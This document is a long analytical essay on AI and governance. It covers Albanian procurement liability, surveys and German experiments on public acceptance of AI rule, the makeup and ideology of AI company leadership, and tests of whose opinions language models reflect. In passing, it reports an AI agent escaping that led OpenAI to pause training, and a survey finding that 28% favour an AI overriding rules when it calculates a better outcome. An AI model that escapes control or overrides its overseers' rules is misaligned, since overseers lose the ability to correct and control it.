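Making a human answer for everything works well when that person really decides, but it is unfair when an official must sign hundreds of awards that nobody in the office could check. The official would take the blame for the program's errors, while the people who wrote its instructions might escape it. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause, even when the employer did nothing wrong. A state could partly solve the problem by accepting liability for its AI in the same way. A company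 that unfairly lost the ambulance contract would then be compensated without having to prove who made the mistake.

Compensation would not show the public who was at fault or remove that person from office. That would require a named official to understand the reasons for each award and sign it before it took effect, and losing bidders would need a right to see those reasons. Albania could write both rules into its procurement law before it builds the system. The rules would move the planned Diella from step three back to step two, but they would also bring back an official who signs off on awards, whom Rama hoped to remove from the process.

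## Surveys and experiments on whether people would accept rule by AI

In 2021, about half of the Europeans in a university survey said they would give AI some of the seats in their parliament. In 2024, hardly anyone in Brighton or Cheyenne voted for an AI candidate. In October 2025, the university behind the 2021 survey found that nine in ten Europeans would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to an AI boss that never does. People answer very differently depending on what the AI would do, whom it would replace and whether a human would still make the final decision, so these results don't necessarily show that opinion changed.

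### AI members of parliament

The parliament figure comes from *European Tech Insights 2021*, for which IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States in January 2021. The survey asked how they would feel about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving the vacated seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Across the European countries, 51% were in favour. Support there ranged from 66% in Spain to 31% in the United Kingdom, with 59% in Italy and 46% in Germany. It was 75% in China and 40% in the United States. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea, while most of those over 55 did not.

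IE University announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots, but the survey question was about only some of the seats. Human members could outvote a minority of AI members and later pass a law to remove them, so this arrangement would fall far short of handing government over to AI.

The question also combined three proposals: fewer politicians, AI in their place, and an AI devoted to the respondent's own interests. Reducing the number of politicians is popular by itself. In September 2020, four months before the survey, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament by more than a third. No legislator could deliver the third proposal to everybody, because people's interests conflict.

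Even the narrow majority is doubtful. The 51% matches a simple average of the nine countries, which gives Estonia's 1.3 million people the same weight as Germany's 83 million. Weighting the countries by population lowers it to about 50%. Respondents also had no "don't know" option. Between 11% and 41% of Europeans chose that option when IE University offered it on other subjects in the same survey, so support for AI members would probably have fallen below half if it had been offered here too.

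In the same survey, only about 30% of Europeans preferred an AI to a human for deciding on their welfare payments, and 25% for deciding on their mortgage. It would be odd to trust AI with the nation's laws but not with your own benefits claim, so some of the people who backed AI members of parliament were probably expressing dissatisfaction with the current ones.

The 2021 result is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT. It also doesn't fit a clear trend. In 2019, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported that a quarter of respondents in eight countries preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. The question had changed by 2021, so support did not necessarily double. In 2024, 34% of young Europeans surveyed by IE University said they would trust an AI app to vote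 for them.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) surveyed 3,010 adults in ten European countries. It did not repeat the parliament question, but only 9.7% of respondents preferred the flawless AI boss, and 81% would not let an AI manage their personal finances. Views about bosses may not carry over to governments, since people may want a boss who understands what it is like to have a sick child. Many respondents may also have doubted that an AI could be flawless. Still, anyone who cared only about results and took the question literally should have picked the AI.

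### Trust in chatbots and trust in politicians

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, has produced more favourable figures for AI. Each round of its Global Dialogues surveys about 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots, according to CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026). But when asked directly, only 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

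The second figure has hardly changed. It was 36.6% in the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. It is also the more relevant figure, because someone can trust a chatbot to explain a tax form without wanting it to decide tax rates.

The 58% is harder to interpret. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* reports two separate results, that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and that 28% trusted elected officials to do so. If that is right, the share who trusted their chatbot but not their officials could be from 30% (if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot) to 58% (if nobody trusted both). The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the share who think AI could make better decisions than local representatives, but this contradicts the organisation's other reports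 and looks like a mix-up.

Project Liberty also objects that the comparison is uneven, partly because chatbots flatter their users. A representative has to disappoint someone when two groups of voters want opposite things, but a chatbot can agree with each of them in separate conversations. If a chatbot had to choose between a hospital and a flood wall, half the town might trust it less.

The same review of the year reports that 28% of participants thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. This comes closer to full handover than anything else in the Global Dialogues. It is a large minority for such a drastic idea, though the question assumes the AI has calculated correctly and does not specify who decides what counts as better.

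The samples from any one country are also very small. A round of 1,000 people spread over 70 countries averages about 14 per country, which may give a rough impression of world opinion but is too few to show what Albanians think of Diella.

### The German experiments

In April 2019, the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an experiment in which 572 people in Germany read a short text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. EU politicians made the decision in the first (182 readers), an AI made it alone in the second (204), and in the third an AI suggested a budget and the politicians passed it (186). Every version included the same pie chart of the same budget. This avoided much of the problem with survey questions, which usually change several things at once.

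Starke and Lünich then had the readers rate the decision on five-point scales for three kinds of perceived legitimacy. "Input" was whether people like them could take part in the decision and influence it. "Throughput" was whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. "Output" was whether readers thought the process would achieve goals such as protecting the environment, and whether they accepted the decision, agreed with it and were satisfied with it. The table gives each version's difference, in points, from the one in which politicians decided alone.

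| What readers rated | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision (input) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the process (throughput) | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| Achieving the goals (output) | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.22 |
| Approval of the decision (output) | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.35 |

Starke and Lünich expected AI to score higher than the politicians on output, but it scored lower. The budget was identical, so readers were rating it lower because AI had made it. Most of that gap disappeared when politicians approved the AI's budget. In terms of the tax office example, readers were about as happy with step two as with no AI, and objected when humans were no longer involved.

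Participants felt that AI reduced their say even when politicians made the final decision. They already felt that politicians barely listened to them, rating their say under politicians alone at an average of only 1.9 out of 5.

The differences are modest, at half a point or less. The readers were unpaid volunteers from a research panel, and 59% had been to university, which may have made them friendlier to the EU than most Germans are. They had only been governed by politicians, and some may have preferred that because it was familiar. Starke and Lünich also told them little about how the AI would decide what makes a good budget, so some readers might have objected more to the vague description than to the AI itself.

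*With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run in the summer of 2022 on 1,205 Germans, with quotas for age, gender and education. Either an AI or a council of citizens proposed sites for wind turbines, and a regional authority had to approve them in both cases. Participants thought the AI version gave citizens slightly less say, by 0.23 points, but rated the two about equally on process and results. The difference in say is unsurprising because the AI was compared with a citizens' council, which few planning authorities use, and there might have been no difference if it had been compared with an ordinary planning office.

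Some participants also read a German minister's statement presenting energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. If people were more willing to hand decisions to machines in an emergency, the statement should have made the AI version more acceptable. It made no detectable difference, though Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier and many participants were probably already worried about energy.

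### Distrust of politicians

Diego Rubio, who then ran IE University's Center for the Governance of Change, told TechCentral that the 2019 answers probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Two years later Oscar Jonsson, another IE University researcher, pointed to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy", as quoted in Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Respondents to the 2021 survey said ending corruption would do the most to improve their belief in democracy, which Rama promised to do when he appointed Diella.

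Distrust of politicians can't be the whole explanation for support for AI. Populists tend to distrust politicians most, yet a survey study by Pascal König found that they appear to oppose AI in political decision-making. They may see a machine run by experts as another elite. China, where polls usually record high trust in the government, also had the highest support for AI members of parliament, although people there may not feel free to answer such questions honestly. In the wind turbine experiment, people who trusted politicians more tended to rate the process as more legitimate, even when an AI had proposed the sites.

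That last result makes sense because governments would be the ones using the AI. According to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), more than four in ten people think AI could help governments improve services or reduce costs, but fewer are confident that governments would provide safeguards such as human oversight. Someone who thinks officials are corrupt may like the idea of a neutral machine but still expect those officials to manipulate it.

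### Wording, and what people picture

German surveys show how much a question's wording can affect the answer. In a 2021 IE University survey, 46% of Germans supported giving AI seats in parliament. Lünich and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which only about 15% supported using AI in political decisions, even though that is a milder proposal. The surveys' methods and dates differ, but IE University's question made AI in politics sound much more attractive by offering respondents fewer politicians and an algorithm that worked for them.

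Public support also depends on how much the AI replaces people. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that people tend to support AI where it adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and are more sceptical where it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights. The EU budget experiment fits this pattern. The drop from 58% to 37% in the Global Dialogues does too, if people took "trust" to mean AI helping them and "decisions" to mean AI replacing them.

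Respondents also have to imagine the AI. In 2021 many would have pictured something like the algorithm that recommends films, and in 2025 they would probably have pictured ChatGPT. Neither is much like a superintelligence, and Biały and colleagues found that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, was almost absent from the studies. A more realistic picture could move opinion either way. An AI that had cured cancer would have a much stronger claim to competence, but people might also be more afraid of an AI they could not switch off.

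A good question about handing power to AI would therefore describe what the AI could do, which decisions it would make and whether people could remove it. IE University's parliament question didn't say whether people could remove the AI, so a supporter might have been agreeing to a five-year trial or to a permanent change. Pollsters could randomly assign half of a sample to each version. If support were much lower for the permanent change, that would suggest the public shares Teslo's main worry.

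### Acceptance and the right to rule

These surveys and experiments concern legitimacy in the descriptive sense, meaning whether people accept a ruler's authority. Acceptance matters in practice because a government that most people reject has to rely on force or deception. But a majority's acceptance does not make the rule rightful. In a 1959 Swiss referendum, about two thirds of the men who voted refused to give women the vote. The result accurately measured opinion among Swiss men, but it did not justify excluding women. If 51% of a country wanted an AI government, the other 49% could still ask what gave it authority over them.

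The unpopularity of rule by AI doesn't prove that it would be wrong. In the budget experiment, readers rated an identical budget lower when a machine had made it. Someone who judges governments purely by results could conclude that the readers were prejudiced, while someone who values procedure would reply that they had noticed a real loss, because nobody they could vote out had made the decision. The experiment can't show which view is right.

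Answering a pollster is also not the kind of consent Locke had in mind. Respondents give up nothing, aren't bound by their answers and usually spend only a few seconds on them. A referendum after months of public argument would be much better evidence of what people were willing to accept.

The companies that build AI may also be able to change what people accept. In one round of the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 42.8% of participants turned to AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. It warned that whoever controls such systems has significant influence over people's decisions. If a company trained its chatbot to speak well of government by AI, later polls would partly measure how persuasive the chatbot was.

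The public does not seem eager to give the companies that kind of power. The Global Dialogues found that people trust AI tools but distrust the companies that make them. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, and about 3 points more likely if it put governments rather than technology companies in charge. However, Brazilians slightly preferred the companies to be in charge, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference between the two.

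## Who leads the AI companies, and the criticism of what they believe

Critics often complain that the people who run the AI companies are too alike to decide for everyone. Some object to who the leaders are, mostly men from the same few universities and firms, and others object to what they believe. These criticisms need different evidence, because people can share a background without sharing an ideology, or the reverse.

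### Two head counts

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within a week. The only two women on the board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left. The interim board consisted of three white men: Bret Taylor, a software executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Thorbecke contrasted the board's makeup with the company's stated mission to benefit all of humanity in *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives*. Two members of Congress urged OpenAI to diversify the board quickly, and Taylor said it would.

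OpenAI kept the promise at first:

| Date | Directors | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal, November 2023 | 6 | 2 |
| Interim board, late November 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 8 | 2 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 2 |

The count for June 2026 comes from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has since announced three more directors, all men: the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If nobody has left, women hold 18% of the seats, down from 33% before the crisis.

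The board has become more varied in other ways. The financier Adebayo Ogunlesi comes from Lagos, and Vélez founded the largest digital bank in Latin America. But nearly all the directors have run a large company or institution. Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team, suggested to Thorbecke that OpenAI give a seat to a working artist, and others proposed labour leaders. OpenAI has appointed neither. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointment of Vélez and Vince as preparation for selling shares to the public.

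In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg recruited a team at Meta to build superintelligence. Gizmodo's *As Zuck Races to Build Godlike AI* counted one woman and no Black or Latino researchers among the first 18 confirmed members. Many of the 18 were of Asian descent, and most had attended elite schools and worked at leading Silicon Valley firms.

That July the investor Deedy Das published a list of 44 members, which he said came from a Meta employee. By his count, half were from China and three quarters were first-generation immigrants. Meta has since reorganised its AI division and cut several hundred jobs there, but there seems to be no later public count of the team's women or Black members. Women's Agenda's *The 5 male ‘demi-gods’ of AI need our vigilance* reports that Meta, Google and Microsoft have stopped publishing diversity data.

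Gizmodo concluded that the 18 had the "same worldview", but its only evidence was that they had attended similar schools and worked for similar employers. Although schools and employers can shape people, they are weak evidence of a shared worldview in a team where, if Das was right, most members grew up outside the United States.

### Executives, directors and researchers

The leaders of AI companies vary more in race than in sex. Women's Agenda points out that the five best-known are all men: Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. But Hassabis's mother is from Singapore, the chief executives of Google and Microsoft both grew up in India, and Meta's Alexandr Wang is the son of Chinese immigrants. The phrase "white men" accurately described OpenAI's interim board, but it does not describe the leaders of the whole industry.

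A few women have reached the level just below. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president. Fidji Simo held the second-highest post at OpenAI until July 2026, when she moved to a part-time advisory role because a chronic illness had worsened, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The five also went to a small set of universities. Altman dropped out of Stanford and Zuckerberg out of Harvard. Amodei has a doctorate from Princeton, Hassabis studied at Cambridge, and Musk studied at the University of Pennsylvania.

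The phrase "white men" is even less accurate for researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. These figures measure education, not ethnicity, and they are four years old, but they show that the field depends heavily on people from Asia. It also has far fewer women than men. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, reported in 2019 that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook (now Meta) and 10% at Google. The companies no longer publish such data, so it is hard to tell how much has changed.

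The researchers come from many countries, but their pay sets them apart from almost everyone else. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, puts standout researchers' pay at $5 million or more a year, which is more in a week than a typical American household earns in a year. Shareholders can make even more. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing raised over $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that price, an employee who owned a thousandth of the company would have $1.5 billion. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, but Inside Philanthropy reports that he has investments in about 400 other companies.

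People this rich have much less to lose than most if AI replaces human labour, and many of them would gain from it. They can care about everyone else and still underestimate how hard it is to lose a job.

### The "white guy problem"

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI and society, made the criticism famous in June 2016 with her *New York Times* article "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She argued that AI would reflect the values of its creators, so it mattered who designed it and who sat on company boards. She cited Google photo software that had labelled Black people as gorillas and Nikon cameras that had asked Asian people whether they had blinked. She also noted that the people who warned most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men. She suggested that they might worry most about a machine more powerful than they were because existing machines did not treat them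 unfairly.

Crawford co-founded AI Now, and in 2019 she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker published its report *Discriminating Systems*. They argued that the industry's lack of diversity and the bias in its products were two aspects of the same problem. They rejected the usual explanation that too few women and minorities apply, and said companies should look at how they pay, promote and treat their current employees.

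Crawford and AI Now argue that the people who build AI notice some problems and miss others, and that what they notice determines what they build.

The best-known evidence for the first step comes from software that analyses faces. Joy Buolamwini, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that face-detection software did not recognise her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The companies soon released versions that made far fewer of these mistakes, so the fault could have been fixed earlier if somebody had looked for it.

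One of the three programs came from a Chinese company and did almost as badly on darker-skinned women as the worst American one, so white engineers were not the whole problem. A team in Beijing could overlook the same people as a team in California if neither team employed such people or had enough photographs of them.

Missing data is a subtler case. In the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*, an account of a panel discussion, Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT notes that producing data costs money and that people don't always care to know about maternal mortality, evictions or violence against women. If nobody has counted the evictions in a city, an engineer can't train a model to predict them there. D'Ignazio's lab has worked with activists who research the killing of women in Latin America, a subject that a company selling chatbots may not prioritize.

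The best evidence for the second step comes from medicine. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson found that all-female teams with American biomedical patents were 35% more likely than all-male teams to invent things for women's health. The inventors were not assigned to topics at random, so the figure doesn't prove that being a woman caused the choice, but it fits the idea that people invent for needs they know about.

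A more direct test comes from an experiment in AI, published in 2020, in which Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each write a program to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the quality of the training data, among other things, and found that biased data caused most of the bias. Women and minority engineers did not write less biased programs than others, which counts against the hope that hiring them will make each product fairer. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging predictions across groups gave better results. A mixed team could have the same advantage if it combined its members' judgements and did not just follow the boss.

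It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. Researchers have measured whose opinions language models reflect, but a model learns from so much human writing that its makers' backgrounds may matter less than the texts and instructions they choose. The makers still decide which answers to reward, however.

### TESCREAL

Gebru (2022) linked the leaders' identity to their ideology. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, she described effective altruists as an "overwhelmingly white male group" whose ideas were driving AI research and causing a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

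*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 68.8% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey were male and 75% were white, which means that between about 44% and 69% were both. Their average age was 32, and they were highly educated. This is certainly not a cross-section of humanity, but "overwhelmingly" white and male is too strong a description of the movement as a whole. Its leaders could be less diverse than its members.

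In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* that set effective altruism among seven related beliefs. They named the group TESCREAL, after its initials:

- Transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits
- Extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligence will soon transform the world
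- Cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through the universe
- Rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funding and ideas, and descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity through selective breeding. They say the movements also share a dream that artificial general intelligence would bring about a utopia, and that this dream helps explain why companies are trying to build a system that can do everything.

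They would rather have systems with narrow, defined uses. An engineer can test a chest X-ray program on thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, but nobody can list everything that a general system should be able to do safely. This part of the paper is persuasive even if one rejects all of its historical claims about eugenics.

Torres has since broadened the term. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), they call TESCREAL "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview" and say that anyone who accepts that worldview is a TESCREAList. If so, the claim that Silicon Valley's leaders are TESCREALists is nearly true by definition. The claim would be more informative if critics first defined the beliefs and then counted how many leaders held them, which nobody appears to have done.

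Torres also argues that AI safety researchers traditionally understood an "aligned" superintelligence to be one that creates a utopia of digital posthumans. Torres bases this on Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk, which includes extinction and anything else that would permanently prevent humanity from reaching its potential. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, who would count a future without advanced technology as a disaster. But engineers can use the field's terms without sharing its founders' hopes. Many people who work on alignment want a model that obeys its users and doesn't kill anyone, and would be content if no one ever colonized the galaxy.

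The acronym also groups together people who strongly reject one another's conclusions. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who once wrote a cosmist manifesto, was scornful when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about superintelligence. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) calls the episode part of a media strategy by effective altruists. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), published on a rationalist website, accuses the company's leaders of failing to act as people with their stated fears should.

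Torres could reply that these are disagreements within one tradition, since the two sides may want a similar future and differ mainly about the danger of getting there. This is plausible as intellectual history. For policy, though, the difference between wanting to build superintelligence now and wanting to forbid it matters a great deal, and the label covers both.

### What talk of superintelligence does

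James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Ireland, made a different criticism in "The Politics of Superintelligence", a 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*. He focused more on what AI leaders' talk achieves than on what they privately believe. When superintelligence becomes the main political question, he argued, the people building it look like the natural authorities on it, while the AI already used in workplaces and public services gets less scrutiny. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, takes a similar position. It says it also takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks extreme hopes and fears about superintelligence get too much attention and hide questions about who is responsible.

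This criticism applies even if every leader is sincere. A chief executive who is afraid of his product still gains influence when governments ask him how to control it. But it doesn't follow that the danger is imaginary. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 because an AI agent escaped, which makes it harder to treat loss of control as a distraction. Legislators can also deal with both loss of control and the harms of AI already in use. A right to appeal automated welfare decisions competes with a rule about testing frontier models only for legislators' time.

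### Effective altruism and the companies

Williams's objection that effective altruism is too closely tied to the AI industry is partly about a conflict of interest, and there is decent evidence of one. Joe Carlsmith spent more than six years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the movement. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character. Jacob Trefethen left the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, and runs the OpenAI Foundation's programme on curing diseases. People who might have criticised the companies from outside now have colleagues, salaries and sometimes shares inside them.

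Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement to 2008, when he took an interest in GiveWell, a charity evaluator. His sister Daniela later married one of GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky, and their 2017 wedding website said both were excited about effective altruism. In 2023 Dario said he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, which she thought was a bit outdated.

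Shultz finds these denials ridiculous, and Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". But whether people call themselves effective altruists is a poor guide to what they believe. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a great many people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Some have probably changed their minds, and others have just found a less embarrassing name since Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor, was convicted of fraud.

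Anthropic encourages its staff to give shares to charity, and Shultz cites reports that some employees intend to support groups linked to effective altruism. If those gifts became a large part of the movement's income, a law that halted Anthropic's work would also reduce funding for the people best placed to argue for that law. They might argue for it anyway, but outsiders would be right to wonder whether the money influenced them.

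There are also reasons to doubt that the movement has been captured. Coxon, who had links to effective altruism according to Goertzel, left in opposition to the company two months before his shares were due to vest. Goertzel takes the links as a sign of manipulation, but they also make Coxon's decision to give up the money some evidence against Williams's argument. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, urged its members in 2025 to work on neglected problems, including the concentration of power in human hands, which is close to what the movement's critics worry about.

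By September 2026 officials in the Trump administration were also attacking the movement, but they wanted to avoid regulation, whereas Williams wants the movement's influence reduced so that others can oppose the companies more firmly. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Forlini reports that opponents of regulation use such attacks to discredit fears about AI in general.

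That tactic avoids the question of whether the fears are justified, which doesn't depend on who popularised them. The fears have also spread beyond the small group of effective altruists. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

### Ownership

Both criticisms may give too much weight to personality. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and universities can't pay for that. Whoever runs an AI company has to persuade investors to supply the money. If a nurse from Lagos replaced Altman, she would face the same investors, bills and competitors, and would probably make many of the same decisions.

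D'Ignazio, who cares a great deal about who builds technology, largely agrees. She doubts that feminist AI is possible under the present economic system and would change who owns the data and the machines. The panel she spoke on also heard how incentives can defeat good intentions. A proposed Colorado law would have required companies to test for bias in AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Musk's xAI sued, the US Department of Justice joined the suit, and the final version was much weaker.

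But concentrated ownership can also make one person's beliefs matter more. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so other shareholders can't remove him, and his opinions about superintelligence matter far more than those of an ordinary chief executive.

The Brookings commentary suggests looking below the companies' leaders to the employees who can improve a frontier model. It argues that there are very few of them, that losing them would seriously harm the companies, and that they come from a wider range of backgrounds than their bosses. These employees could demand a seat on the board or a formal right to be consulted.

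Employees do have power, but the best example of it is not very reassuring. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They got most of what they wanted, and the new board consisted of three white men. Employees who own shares may also side with the owners. Employees' bargaining power could shrink quickly at companies where AI already writes most of the code.

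### A diverse board without accountability

Buolamwini told Thorbecke in 2023 that an appointment is worth little without the power to make decisions, and that a company can even use a token one "to thwart scrutiny without making change".

OpenAI's structure shows the limits of changing who sits on a board. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors also vote on the company's board, assuming nobody has left, so they mostly supervise themselves. Altman is one of the nine. If he proposed to release a model that worried the foundation, he would take part in both boards' discussions. Replacing half the other directors with women from Africa and Asia would bring in new knowledge, but it would not give the public any way to remove them.

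The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano, who joined it in September. They attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. The OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He may disagree with his colleagues more usefully than a director chosen to look different from them, even though he is another American man with a background in AI and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. According to Inside Philanthropy, the committee can require changes to a model or delay its release, so his disagreement could affect what OpenAI releases and when.

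The public still has no say in who sits on the committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who answer to elected governments, spent a year reviewing OpenAI's structure and obtained commitments from the company. This provides some outside control, but only through two American states, while OpenAI's products affect people almost everywhere.

*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent. This objection would apply equally to a company whose leaders matched the world's population in sex, race and opinion, because nobody would have chosen them either. Buolamwini answered that self-regulation is not enough and that governments should pass serious laws. A law would bind a company's board whoever sat on it, unless the companies first did to the law what xAI did in Colorado.

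## Tests of whose opinions language models reflect

Critics of the AI companies fear that a narrow group of people will spread its own opinions through its products. Researchers can test part of this by putting the same questions to a language model and to the public, then checking whether the model's answers are closer to one group's than to another's. This comparison works even if the model doesn't believe anything.

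### How to score a model against a poll

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls of Americans, on subjects from abortion to automation. Pew had recorded who gave each answer, so the researchers could work out how 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65, had responded. They put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

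A language model gives every answer option a probability, while a person picks only one. For a question with options A to D, Santurkar and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the four letters and scaled them to add up to 100%. They could then compare each model's spread of answers with the spread among people.

The comparison has to take account of the order of the answers. If everybody worries about something "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used a distance, W, that measures how much of one spread would have to move, and how many places, to turn it into the other. (Statisticians call it the Wasserstein distance.) With N ordered answers, W can be at most N − 1, so the score for one question is

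score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0 means that all the people chose one end of the scale and the model chose the other.

Suppose that 10% of people choose the first of four answers, 20% the second, 30% the third and 40% the fourth, while the model's shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Matching the model's shares to people's means moving 30% three places, from the first answer to the fourth, which adds 0.9 to the distance, and 10% one place, from the second to the third, which adds 0.1. W is therefore 1.0, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

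That looks respectable for a model whose answers are the exact reverse of the public's. Other models would score as follows on the same question:

| The model's answers | W | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each answer | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the fourth answer, the public's favourite | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the first answer | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The model that answers at random scores highest, and the one that always gives the most popular answer scores no higher than the one that has everything backwards. The score rewards a model for covering the range of opinion, so a model with no particular leaning can score high without representing anyone well.

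### The findings of 2023

Companies usually make a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, mostly from the internet, and then tuning it, partly with ratings of its answers from people they pay. Santurkar and colleagues tested models of both kinds. OpenAI's base model davinci matched the opinions of liberal and very conservative Americans equally well, scoring 0.77 with both. A tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched both groups less closely, scoring 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative. It also matched people with high incomes slightly better than people with low incomes, while the base model did the opposite.

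Some of the drop came from the tuned model's certainty. It typically gave one answer a probability of more than 99%, and its almost unanimous approval of Joe Biden made it a caricature of a liberal. Some of the base models' better scores may have come from answering nearly at random. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models' survey answers moved towards chance once researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options.

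Even the least typical of the 60 groups was closer to overall American opinion than any of the nine models. Most models differed from overall opinion about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. All the models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

The same year, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 countries who had answered the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion, family and trust. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 countries with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers tended to fit worse as that distance increased, with a correlation of −0.70 (−1 is a perfect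 inverse relationship). Atari and colleagues concluded that GPT's psychology was WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

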